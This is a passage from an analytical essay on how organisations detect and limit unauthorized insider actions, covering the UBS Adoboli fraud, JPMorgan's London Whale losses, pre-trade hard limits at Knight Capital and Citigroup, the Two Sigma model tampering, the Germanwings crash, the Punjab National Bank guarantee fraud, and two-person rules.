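On 19 August the supervisor also heard about the one-sided internal futures. Adoboli said he had been too busy to enter some new ETF trades and had used internal futures to stand in for them. He was admitting to recording trades that had not happened, which was how he hid his losses. His managers told him in writing that this was unacceptable, but didn't properly investigate.

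**Profit-and-loss suspensions.** Product Control could suspend part of a trader's profit or loss if, for example, a wrongly entered trade had distorted the figures. Adoboli requested suspensions totalling $1.6 billion in August. A junior controller neither challenged them adequately nor took them to a superior. According to FINMA, the trading systems at one point showed losses of $1 billion, and Adoboli persuaded Product Control that these were booking errors he would soon correct. The $1 billion figure was in fact roughly the size of the real losses.

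UBS's month-end check for July found a balance-sheet discrepancy of CHF 209 million on the desk. The desk still hadn't cleared it when the check closed on 11 August. Staff reported it to senior people in the division on 19 August and formally asked Adoboli to explain it on 24 August. An operational risk committee then discussed the discrepancy and decided that no money was at risk. Adoboli cleared it on 31 August, and the operations staff confirmed the next day that the positions showed no remaining exposure. UBS discovered the fraud two weeks later.

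### Alarms that reached the wrong person

Until April 2011 the desk's supervisor sat near the traders in London. A supervisor in New York then took over, but the portal kept sending reports of cancelled, amended and late ETF trades to the former supervisor. FINMA found that he received and acknowledged the warnings, although they were no longer his responsibility.

The previous supervisor, named Greenidge in The Local's trial report, told the court that he didn't know the desk's limits because he was no longer in charge. When Adoboli reported a one-day profit of $1 million that August, Greenidge replied that Adoboli must have "a book the size of a small planet". Greenidge denied knowing about the umbrella. UBS dismissed him for gross negligence.

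The portal's report on late and amended futures trades did not work until 26 August, and then it went only to the traders. Operations staff could flag items for the supervisor to review but apparently never did, despite the large number of alerts. For several months, nobody produced a separate, important control report or noticed that it was missing.

### Why so few people acted

UBS failed to detect some of what Adoboli was doing because its risk system accepted trades without a real counterparty, its futures report didn't work, and its limits applied to a net figure that he could falsify. Better software could have fixed each of these problems. But the four limit breaches, the jump in revenue, the billion-dollar breaks and the suspensions all reached somebody who could have investigated. FINMA concluded that UBS would have discovered the fraud sooner if its controls had not failed.

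By August 2011, UBS needed people to act on the alarms it already had. The failures in the two and a half years before that summer are harder to classify. Poor detection may well have been the bigger problem then, because Adoboli's unauthorized positions were much smaller and may have set off few alarms.

The operations staff also had reasons not to treat the alarms as urgent. They saw their job as helping traders clear breaks, and some people in the middle office hoped to become traders themselves. The ETF desk had always caused many breaks, so junior staff came to expect them, much as managers at National Australia Bank had discounted limit breaches. Still, staff needed no special skill to see that a billion-dollar discrepancy mattered on a desk that had earned $9 million the year before.

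UBS staff were usually willing to close a query once Adoboli had offered an explanation or changed an entry. At Société Générale, the capital calculation had exposed Kerviel because he could no longer remove the figure by cancelling his trades. For UBS's alarms to expose Adoboli in the same way, someone outside the desk needed to keep each query open until they had evidence from another source, such as confirmation from the supposed buyer.

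Some of his fellow traders knew more than the control staff. Hughes testified that all four traders on the desk knew about the umbrella, according to *Entire UBS ETF desk knew about Adoboli's hidden profits, court hears*. MyJoyOnline reports that Adoboli told a UBS lawyer his colleagues had known about fake trades since May, though not how large his positions were. The FSA didn't record whether he took two weeks' leave. If one of these colleagues had covered for him, his leave might have revealed little, so whoever covers for a trader on leave should come from another desk.

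### Fines and new guidance

The FSA first set the fine at £42.4 million, 15 per cent of the division's revenue over the previous year, then reduced it to £29.7 million because UBS settled early. The reduced fine was about 2 per cent of what Adoboli had lost. UBS took back or withheld more than £34 million in pay from the employees involved. FINMA capped the investment bank's risk-weighted assets, banned it from acquisitions, and required it to get approval for new business that would make its operations more complex.

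*Unauthorised trading frameworks* (2025), published by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, addresses many of the gaps at UBS. It recommends combining warnings about each trader from different departments. FINMA had found that UBS's control departments never put their information together. The paper also lists avoiding mandatory holiday as potentially suspicious behaviour and suggests that banks consider simulating unauthorized trading to test their controls.

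The FMSB doesn't count a soft block, a warning that the trader can override, as a control, even if someone else in the trader's business unit must be told about it. UBS's limits had a similar weakness, since reports of breaches went to the front office. The FMSB published the final version of its statement of good practice in October 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *FMSB publishes final statement of good practice on unauthorised trading frameworks* (2025).

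### The trial

Adoboli faced two charges of fraud and four of false accounting, covering October 2008 to September 2011, according to The Local's *Jury considers verdict in UBS trader fraud trial* (2012). He admitted exceeding his limits and entering fictitious trades, but argued that he did so to make profits for UBS and in line with its culture, as Fox Business' *Ex-UBS rogue trader Adoboli tries again for appeal* reports. He said he had "lost control" in the summer of 2011 but had never acted dishonestly. City AM's *UBS trader Adoboli tells court that he lost control* reports that he called compliance rules "aspirational" and claimed traders had to bend them to meet senior managers' goals. His lawyer said traders felt free to ignore risk limits as long as they made money, according to Shirbon's *UBS risk limits "didn't matter"*.

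The regulators' findings support part of this defence, since UBS tolerated breaches and rewarded a trader who committed them. But a supervisor who overlooks a $200 million position has not agreed to one of $11.8 billion. Adoboli's false trades also count against him, because he would have had much less reason to make them if he had believed his managers approved of the real ones.

On 20 November 2012 the jury convicted Adoboli on both counts of fraud by abuse of position and acquitted him on all four counts of false accounting. Mr Justice Keith accepted that Adoboli had begun by trying to maximize the bank's profits, and that his bonus and career were secondary. Keith suspected that the jury had acquitted Adoboli of false accounting only because it wasn't sure he had entered the false trades mainly for his own financial gain.

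One of the fraud convictions covered an earlier period in which his trading had caused no provable loss. He received four years for it and seven for the later period, to be served concurrently. An employee could therefore be guilty of abusing his position even without a provable loss to his employer.

The Court of Appeal refused him permission to challenge the convictions and called the case against him "overwhelming", according to The Local's *Ex-UBS banker loses appeal of UK jail term*. The FCA, the FSA's successor, banned him from regulated financial work in its *Final Notice* (2015).

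## 2012 to 2025, open limit breaches and automated trading

Kerviel and Adoboli falsified trades to make their positions appear within their limits. UBS had tolerated smaller breaches it noticed, which suggests that traders may not always need to hide breaches. In 2012 JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on positions that broke its limits openly and often.

When people ignore a limit, a firm can have a computer enforce it before an order reaches the market. American regulators already required brokers to do this when JPMorgan's losses began. Later cases at the trading firm Knight Capital and the bank Citigroup showed that the effectiveness of such a limit depends heavily on where it is applied and what it counts. At the hedge fund manager Two Sigma, the harm came from changes to trading models, which limits on orders are not designed to catch.

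### JPMorgan's open breaches

The main account of the "London Whale" losses is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The losses arose in the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. Its traders in London dealt in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. The face value of their portfolio grew from $51 billion at the start of 2012 to $157 billion by the end of March. One trader, Bruno Iksil, traded so much that people in the market called him the London Whale.

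The office measured its risk in five ways, and the subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the limits and warning levels on those measures between January and April, or about four a working day. The limits were soft, so managers could respond to a breach by cutting the position, allowing an exception or raising the limit. In January the portfolio helped push the whole bank above its VaR limit of $125 million for several days. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase to $140 million.

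At the end of January the office began using a new VaR model, and its reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. The change ended the breach without any reduction in the positions and gave the traders room to add to them.

The bank later found that staff had been running the model by copying figures between spreadsheets, and that one formula was wrong. It should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. Because the sum is twice the average, every change looked half as large as it was. It isn't clear how much of the fall in VaR this error caused. The bank went back to the old model in May.

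Rusnak had kept his VaR down at Allfirst by corrupting the data. At JPMorgan, the office subject to the limit had developed the new formula, and the bank had approved it. Early in 2012, a different risk calculation estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, but a senior risk manager in the office dismissed the result as "garbage".

The traders increasingly valued their positions at favourable prices, which hid part of the loss. By 16 March they had reported a loss of $161 million for the year, but it was $593 million using the midpoint between buyers' and sellers' prices, as they usually had before. Even without knowing the true loss, managers could see that the portfolio had tripled in size and was breaking its limits several times a day.

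### What a pre-trade hard limit checks

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, including when they trade with their own money. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that their controls must do two financial jobs:

- They must stop erroneous orders, which means checking the price and size of each order, or of several over a short period, and looking for signs of duplicates.
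- They must stop orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, above a total amount of credit or capital that the broker has set in advance.

The total has to include orders that are still waiting in the market. Suppose a broker has a limit of $100 million, holds $80 million of shares and has sent orders to buy another $50 million. A check on the shares alone would let it order $20 million more, and if all the orders were filled, it would hold $150 million. A pre-trade check that counted waiting orders would have stopped the broker before it sent the full $50 million.

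The American rule requires brokers to keep these controls under their direct and exclusive control, so a customer can't loosen them. It leaves each broker to decide which of its employees may change a threshold. The broker must also review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

The European Union's rules are more specific about the checks and the overrides. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, a firm that trades by algorithm must limit the price, value and volume of its orders and the number of messages it sends to an exchange. It must count orders toward these limits as soon as it sends them, and block orders from traders who lack permission to trade the security. It may override a block, but only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk department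 must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it.

Britain kept similar requirements after leaving the EU. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, requires trading systems to have suitable thresholds and to prevent erroneous orders. The PRA describes a hard block as one that an individual trader cannot override. Someone else at the bank may still be able to change it.

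### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders to send to exchanges. On 1 August 2012, SMARS received 212 small parent orders from customers and sent out millions of child orders in 45 minutes. These led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million.

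The fault began in 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code in the program. Power Peg had included a counter that stopped it sending child orders once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 it wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the software flag that had once turned Power Peg on.

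Knight ran SMARS on eight servers. A technician copied the new code to seven of them and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, because Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to do so. When the market opened, orders carrying the reused flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending child orders with no counter to stop it. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information didn't reach SMARS.

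From about 8.01 a.m. an internal system had sent Knight staff 97 e-mails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9.30.

Knight had limits, including a $2 million gross limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but it had not connected this limit to the program that sent orders. Its main risk-monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades had happened, didn't display the limits, produced no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large position accumulating when the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where it came from, because the account held positions from several sources.

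By the end, Knight had bought $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks, and sold $3.15 billion more than it had bought in 74 others. Together these positions came to $6.65 billion, more than 3,300 times the account's $2 million limit. If they grew evenly over the 45 minutes, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so enforcing the limit would have stopped the trading in roughly the first second. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped it in less than a minute. But a limit on Knight's overall net position alone would have counted only $350 million, because most of the purchases and sales offset each other.

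Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty program, so its technicians looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse because those servers then ran Power Peg too.

Knight had missed the gap in its own reviews. Before the market access rule took effect, staff listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but didn't ask what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 another desk had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on test data left over from a weekend exercise. Knight fixed that desk's system but didn't consider whether other systems could also send erroneous orders. It did have a better safeguard elsewhere in the firm, where some strategies in one trading group shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

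Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* lists, among the lessons for other brokers, the need for controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. Knight had serious capital problems and merged with a competitor in 2013.

Knight's losses came from a trading program rather than a rogue trader. The program had authority to send orders in the firm's name, and Knight had to honour most of the resulting trades even though nobody at the firm had wanted them. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades only in six stocks whose prices had moved by 30 per cent or more. Barings took 32 months to discover Leeson's losses, while Knight's staff saw the position almost immediately, but the firm still lost $460 million. The program traded so fast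 that even prompt detection was too slow unless something stopped the orders automatically.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup had many of the automatic controls that Knight lacked. They stopped most of a huge mistaken order, but the rest still disturbed share prices across Europe. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the PRA published notices on the case in 2024.

A trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The order screen had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

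A missing data feed made the mistake hard to spot. It was a public holiday in Britain, and the screen couldn't get the index price for the field the trader used to check the basket's value, so the system used −1 instead. Multiplying 58 million by −1 gave −58,000,000, which looked like the sale the trader had intended. According to the FCA, other fields on the screen showed the correct value.

The figures below, from the same notice, follow the basket through Citigroup's systems.

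| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Intended sale | not given | $58 million |
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard limits on the order screen | 58 | $248 billion |
| Released to the execution system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Not accepted by that system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still available to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
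| Sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The hard limits on the order screen applied to each stock separately, blocking any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. With 349 stocks, the $2 billion limit would in principle have allowed a basket of $698 billion, more than the trader had entered. The trader's desk had no hard limit on a basket's total value. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013. By the time of the error it was set at $4 billion and would have cancelled the whole basket.

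The basket did breach a soft limit of $100 million on the total. The warning was one of 711 in a single pop-up window that displayed 18 lines at a time. Because of the missing data, it showed only that the system could not find the basket's value. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without scrolling through them. A final window then showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

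The trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads sales over the day in proportion to normal trading volume. This feature was designed for a different purpose, but it limited the damage more than anything else did. In the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled, the algorithm sold less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion that the execution system had accepted. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the main index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4 per cent from its previous close within five minutes. The loss could have been far larger if the trader had chosen to sell immediately.

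The staff who monitored trading did not stop the mistaken order. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about large orders. When share prices fell, that desk called other parts of Citigroup and read the newswires to find out why. A second team's system filtered out almost all the relevant alerts. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no reply, and tried again four hours later. The trader found the error without their help, while checking a risk report for another reason.

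#### Earlier warnings about the controls

The PRA had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls. In August 2020 it wrote to banks about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades. That same month, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reasons for overriding soft limits. In November a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up warning that turned out to matter, and explained that such warnings appeared often. The loss was minor, but Citigroup did not change the pop-up.

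Some of the harder limits were also easy to weaken. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders made about 985 changes to a limit on the size of price quotes without the committee approval that bank policy required. Of these, 31 raised the limit. The traders didn't know they needed approval. Another important control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved by 5 per cent from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, during the market turmoil at the start of the pandemic, the desk that monitored electronic trading raised this threshold to 15 per cent, and nobody reviewed the new figure until after the 2022 error. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders.

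In January 2021 a business team asked Citigroup's technology staff to switch off a check in one system because another system already performed it. When they did, a software bug also switched off a separate check for duplicate orders. When a client's order malfunctioned that May, the system generated about 600 child orders a second and had produced 1,066,493 by the time staff stopped it. The exchange noticed before Citigroup's monitoring staff, who received no alert because the disabled check would have triggered it.

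Within two weeks of the May 2022 error, Citigroup added a $4 billion hard limit on baskets in London, cut the limit on each stock from $2 billion to $250 million and restored the 5 per cent threshold. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, described the PRA's case as its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

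### Two Sigma, 2019 to 2025

Two Sigma manages more than $60 billion, and computer models make many of its trading decisions. Each model has parameters, which are numbers that determine how it responds to data and how much weight its predictions receive. Two Sigma stored the parameters in a database where many employees could change them, including people whose own models were trading clients' money.

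Employees alerted senior managers in early 2019, according to Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal*. Several people, including a co-founder, proposed solutions but couldn't agree on one. In January 2022 a senior engineer wrote that it was "dangerous" to allow such access. Two Sigma acted that June, after an employee accidentally overwrote the parameters of several models. Staff reversed the changes before the market opened, and the firm then limited access to certain engineers and required written requests.

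By then one employee was already changing parameters deliberately. Between 2021 and 2023 he made dozens of unauthorized changes affecting 14 live models, all built by him or people reporting to him, according to *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprint*, the law firm Carlton Fields' summary of the SEC's case. Some clients lost about $165 million, while others gained more than $400 million that they would not have made if the models had worked as intended. The changes continued into 2023 despite the restrictions of June 2022.

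Two Sigma agreed in January 2025 to pay $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the SEC's claims, which included a separate breach of whistleblower rules. It also repaid the $165 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025).

Prosecutors later charged the employee, Jian Wu, with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. According to Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025), the indictment alleges that he made further changes to conceal the earlier ones once Two Sigma uncovered the scheme, and that he spent part of his pay on a multimillion-dollar Manhattan apartment. These are allegations, not court findings. Two Sigma dismissed him in 2024.

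A limit on order size is poorly suited to catching this, because the altered models could keep sending orders of ordinary size, at ordinary prices, in securities the funds were allowed to hold. A limit on total losses might not have helped either, since the clients' combined gains exceeded their combined losses by more than $235 million. The problem was the reason for the trades, which an individual order doesn't show. The relevant control was over who could change the models, and the weakness resembled Allfirst's, where currency prices passed through Rusnak's computer before reaching the people checking him.

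### When a hard limit works

Hard limits are most useful against actions far larger than anything the firm would normally want. Citigroup's new limit of $4 billion would block a basket of $444 billion, but it would still allow one almost 69 times the $58 million that the trader meant to sell. The bank can't lower the limit to $60 million, because the same desk sometimes has good reasons to trade much larger baskets. For baskets between $60 million and $4 billion, it still needs soft-limit warnings that somebody reads, or a second person's approval.

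Which orders a limit counts together matters as much as the amount it allows. Citigroup's limit on each stock allowed an absurd total across all stocks, and even the reduced limit of $250 million would allow $87 billion across 349 stocks. A limit on each basket has a similar gap because a trader could send one basket after another. The FCA noted that a basket limit also reduces the risk of deliberate abuse, but only a running total across all orders would stop a trader who knows the limit and splits trades to stay under it.

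Such a running total could have stopped some of the earlier rogue traders if it had been calculated from the right records. A hard limit on Kerviel's gross outstanding futures, calculated from the exchange's or the clearing firm's records, would have blocked him long before his position reached €49 billion, because false entries on the trading desk's system could not have lowered that total.

Anyone who can change a hard limit can also undo its effect. If JPMorgan's limits had been hard, the traders would have had to stop and ask for permission, and Dimon's approval of a higher VaR limit suggests they might well have received it. Hard limits would still have been an improvement, because someone would have had to make about 330 decisions that managers could otherwise avoid by doing nothing. But they would have helped much less if the person deciding was also responsible for the portfolio's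 profits. The EU addresses this conflict of interest by requiring the risk department to verify each exception. That requirement does not cover a model change that lowers the measured risk below the limit, because nobody then has to ask for an exception.

Hard limits can also cause losses by blocking half of a transaction. In May 2018 Citigroup was supposed to buy and sell 3.5 million shares in a company at the same time for a client. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff saw the first rejection, split the purchase in two and submitted an order for 2 million shares in time for the closing auction. They didn't notice until after the auction that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The one-sided purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. A firm that adds hard limits also needs to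 make sure its staff can see which orders belong together and what a rejected order was meant to offset.

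## Authorized insiders outside trading, 2015 to 2018

A bank can express most of a trader's authority in money, even if it sometimes measures the wrong amount, but a pilot's authority can't be measured this way. In March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 used his normal access to the controls to crash the airliner, killing all 150 people on board. In 2018 Punjab National Bank in India disclosed a fraud that involved no trading. Staff at one branch had issued guarantees in the bank's name and left them out of its main ledger.

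### Germanwings flight 9525

*Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016) is the official account of the crash by the BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigator. The Airbus A320 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf for Germanwings, part of the Lufthansa group. At 38,000 feet, the captain told the co-pilot that he was leaving the cockpit. Twenty-six seconds after the door closed behind the captain, the co-pilot changed the autopilot's altitude setting from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The aircraft descended steadily and hit the French Alps about ten minutes later.

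An air traffic controller asked about the aircraft's altitude within three minutes. The control centre called eleven times, and the co-pilot never answered. Quick detection made no difference because nobody outside the cockpit could change the autopilot's settings.

The captain couldn't get back into the cockpit. The recorder picked up a request to enter, calls on the interphone and violent blows on the door. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators had required cockpit doors that could resist gunfire and forced entry. On this aircraft, a crew member outside could enter a code that sounded a buzzer, and the pilot inside decided whether to unlock the door. An emergency code, meant for when the pilot had collapsed, opened the door after 15 seconds unless the pilot refused. A refusal disabled the keypad for five minutes, and the pilot could renew the lockout. This design let the crew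 reach an unconscious pilot and let the pilot keep out a hijacker who had learned the code, but it also let a conscious pilot keep out the rest of the crew.

The same kind of door had protected a JetBlue flight in 2012. Its captain began speaking incoherently and left the cockpit, and an off-duty captain took his place beside the first officer. The locked door kept the sick captain out when he tried to return, and passengers restrained him. Because a locked cockpit door protects whoever is inside, it helps only if the dangerous person is outside.

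### Authority that money does not measure

The autopilot accepted every setting the co-pilot chose. It had a hard lower limit on altitude, but this was 100 feet even above mountains. It also had a hard upper limit on speed, and he raised the setting in steps until he reached it, at 350 knots. The ground-proximity alarm worked like a soft limit. It sounded 25 seconds before the impact, but the only person in the cockpit who could respond was the co-pilot, who had caused the danger.

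A limit that compared the chosen altitude with the ground below would have caught this command, but the pilot could still have crashed the aircraft by switching off the autopilot and flying by hand. Pilots need to be able to fly by hand when the automatic systems fail.

The airline also could not have capped the possible harm with a money limit. A bank can close a bad position and, if it has enough capital, absorb the loss, but nobody can reverse a crash. In the terms of the inability argument, the co-pilot caused this harm without acquiring anything, using the aircraft his employer had entrusted to him.

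He may also have rehearsed on the flight to Barcelona that morning, when he set the altitude to 100 feet several times while the captain was out of the cockpit. Controllers had already told the crew to descend, so the aircraft's path looked normal. The aircraft transmitted its altitude setting to the ground, but French controllers' screens did not yet display it.

### An illness nobody reported

Airline pilots of the co-pilot's age had a medical examination every year. Between examinations, the system relied on them to report themselves if they became unfit to fly. The co-pilot had suffered severe depression in 2008 and 2009, and the aviation doctors who examined him afterwards knew about it. When new symptoms appeared in December 2014, he went to other doctors instead. Two weeks before the crash, one of them diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment.

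None of these doctors told the authorities, and Germanwings did not receive all the sick notes they wrote. The co-pilot flew on 35 days in the three months before the crash, and none of the pilots who flew with him reported a concern.

Both he and his doctors had reasons to keep quiet. He had borrowed about €41,000 for his training and had no insurance to replace his future income if he lost his licence. German doctors could go to prison for up to a year for breaching confidentiality. The law allowed disclosure to avert an "imminent danger" but didn't define the term, and BEA found that such uncertainty makes doctors cautious about reporting.

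Aviation medicine tolerates a small risk that a pilot will become incapacitated, because the other pilot can take over. BEA pointed out that this reasoning, known as the "1% rule", fails if the other pilot is outside the cockpit or the sick pilot deliberately endangers the aircraft. It suggested a target at least 100 times stricter, 0.01 per cent, for the risk of missing a mental disorder that could lead to such an act. It acknowledged that this target might be hard to reach. Most specialists it consulted opposed extensive psychiatric testing of every pilot, because serious psychosis is rare, hard to predict and possible to hide.

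### The two-person cockpit rule

Three days after the crash, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, recommended that airlines keep at least two authorized people in the cockpit at all times, or find an equivalent safeguard. When one pilot left, a flight attendant would usually come in. Fortune (2015) reported that Lufthansa's chief executive had at first seen no need for such a change, but the company reversed its position within a day.

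A flight attendant can't fly the aircraft but can open the door. BEA thought a second person's presence might also interrupt a suicidal person's narrowed thinking. It expected the rule to make pilot suicide harder but not impossible.

EASA then asked airlines, pilots and others for their views. Individual pilots sent 86 per cent of the 3,784 responses, so the agency also analysed a smaller sample that gave more weight to other groups. According to EASA's *Summary of survey results on "Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation"* (2016), 165 of the 268 respondents in that sample did not consider the measure effective and appropriate, while 81 did. Respondents worried about security, distraction and extra work for cabin crew. The survey collected opinions and did not measure the rule's effect, and many responses came from the pilots who were to be watched under it.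 EASA warned that the results might not represent the industry.

In July 2016 the agency let airlines decide whether to keep the rule, provided they assessed the risks. German airlines dropped it in 2017. Their association objected to the "frequent and predictable opening of the cockpit door", according to AP. It also compared four other pilot suicides since 1931 with 1,074 hijackings, according to The Local's *Airlines to overturn two-person cockpit rule, two years after Germanwings crash* (2017).

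That comparison is little help in judging the rule. Many of those hijackings happened before airlines strengthened their doors, and the door has to open whenever a pilot goes to the toilet, with or without the rule. The relevant figure is the extra risk from swapping two people at the door instead of letting one out. In 2015, an EASA task force looked for incidents caused by cabin crew in the cockpit and found no reports of any, although airlines in many countries already used the procedure.

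EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), issued in May, once more recommends two people in the cockpit but does not require them. Experience in countries with a mandatory rule, including the United States, China and Japan, and at European airlines that kept it voluntarily, had not revealed any new risk greater than that of a crew member being locked out. The agency is now mainly concerned about a lone pilot becoming incapacitated, though it still considers both incapacity and deliberate acts very unlikely.

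### Punjab National Bank

At Punjab National Bank, insiders misused their power to issue guarantees in the bank's name. Indian importers could ask their bank for a letter of undertaking, a guarantee that allowed them to borrow from another bank abroad. Banks sent these guarantees over SWIFT, the network they use to exchange payment instructions and other messages. The receiving bank relied on the message and couldn't see the sender's books.

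Punjab National Bank had not linked its SWIFT system to its main ledger. According to the bank and Indian investigators, staff at a Mumbai branch sent guarantees over SWIFT for companies connected with the jewellers Nirav Modi and Mehul Choksi without recording them in the ledger. In February 2018 the bank put the amount at about $1.8 billion and later raised the figure to more than $2 billion. Investigators traced the scheme back to 2011, about seven years before it was detected.

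Unlike Kerviel, who had added false trades to the books, the Mumbai staff left real debts out of them. The bank's ledger could still balance because it contained neither the guarantees nor the money owed on them. A daily comparison of outgoing SWIFT messages with ledger entries would have exposed the first unrecorded guarantee. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, said afterwards that it had warned banks about possible misuse of SWIFT at least three times since August 2016.

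The fraud came to light after a deputy manager at the branch retired. In January 2018 the companies asked for new guarantees, and the staff now handling such requests wanted cash as security for the full amount. The companies replied that they had never had to provide it before, but the ledger showed no earlier guarantees. The deputy manager's retirement exposed the fraud because other people took over his work, which is how compulsory leave is supposed to work.

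### Why organisations trust their insiders

Germanwings knew too little about its co-pilot's illness, and Punjab National Bank's ledger omitted the guarantees. Organisations also miss insiders who give plenty of warning. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), written for managers of nuclear facilities, examines such failures in armies, intelligence agencies, banks and other organisations. It later became a chapter of Bunn and Sagan's book *Insider Threats*.

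They argue that organisations with carefully selected staff are especially likely to assume that everyone is loyal. Casinos and diamond mines expect some theft, but an intelligence agency or nuclear plant has reason to emphasise its employees' loyalty because that helps morale. Its managers may then come to believe that insider threats exist only elsewhere. People also tend to trust those they like.

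In 1984, after death threats against the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, officials reorganised her security to stop attackers from outside. Some suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, because she had ordered an assault on Sikh separatists. She refused, saying it would undermine her claim to be secular. Two of the guards, one of them her favourite, killed her that October.

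Checks on new employees miss people who change later. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear facility for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. The Germanwings co-pilot had passed the psychological entry tests before he became ill.

### Why warnings stop moving

Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, after years of telling colleagues that he approved of suicide bombing. Bunn and Sagan explain why nobody removed him. Dismissing an officer took a lot of work, and the army needed psychiatrists. Each base kept its own detailed records on him and destroyed them when he moved, while the reports that followed him were all positive. His superiors knew he would soon transfer and become somebody else's responsibility. Two offices of an FBI-led task force each thought the other was watching his emails to a suspected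 terrorist.

The guide also cites a study of computer sabotage in which 97 per cent of the insiders had already worried a supervisor or colleague. Warnings often exist, then, but the study doesn't show how useful they are, because it looked only at saboteurs and didn't measure how many harmless employees behave in equally worrying ways.

False alarms make the problem worse. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, an American nuclear weapons site. A new detection system was producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras guards needed to check alarms had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard hammering and assumed it was construction work.

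### Why one safeguard is not enough

An insider can learn where a safeguard fails. At a Russian institute that Bunn visited, staff leaving a vault of weapons-grade material had to pass two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian. Every Thursday, work next door set off the more sensitive American detector, so the staff switched it off. An employee planning a theft would have known to do it on a Thursday. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, could search the bureau's database for his name to find out whether anyone was investigating him.

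Tests can fail for the same reason. The contractor guarding Y-12 received $2.2 million in bonuses for its results in mock attacks. Investigators later found that managers had told the guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings the attackers would target.

Bunn and Sagan therefore recommend several layers of protection, designed by people who think like attackers. The layers have to fail for different reasons, and fewer layers meet that condition than an organisation might suppose. In one database of thefts from guarded non-nuclear sites, guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts, so hiring more guards can also increase the number of potential thieves.

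### Two people, and how they fail together

A two-person rule requires two authorized people to take part before an action can happen. When the rule is strict, as with a vault that has two locks, either person can stop the action by refusing. Segregation of duties instead divides a transaction into stages, so a trader can commit the bank before anyone checks the trade.

The protection is much weaker if a dishonest employee can recruit a partner than if the two people act independently. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would rob the vault given the chance. If employees act independently, the chance that two picked at random would both do so is one in a million. But about two pairs in 1,000 contain at least one dishonest person. If that person wins over the other one time in ten, about one pair in 5,000 will rob the vault, which is 200 times the first estimate.

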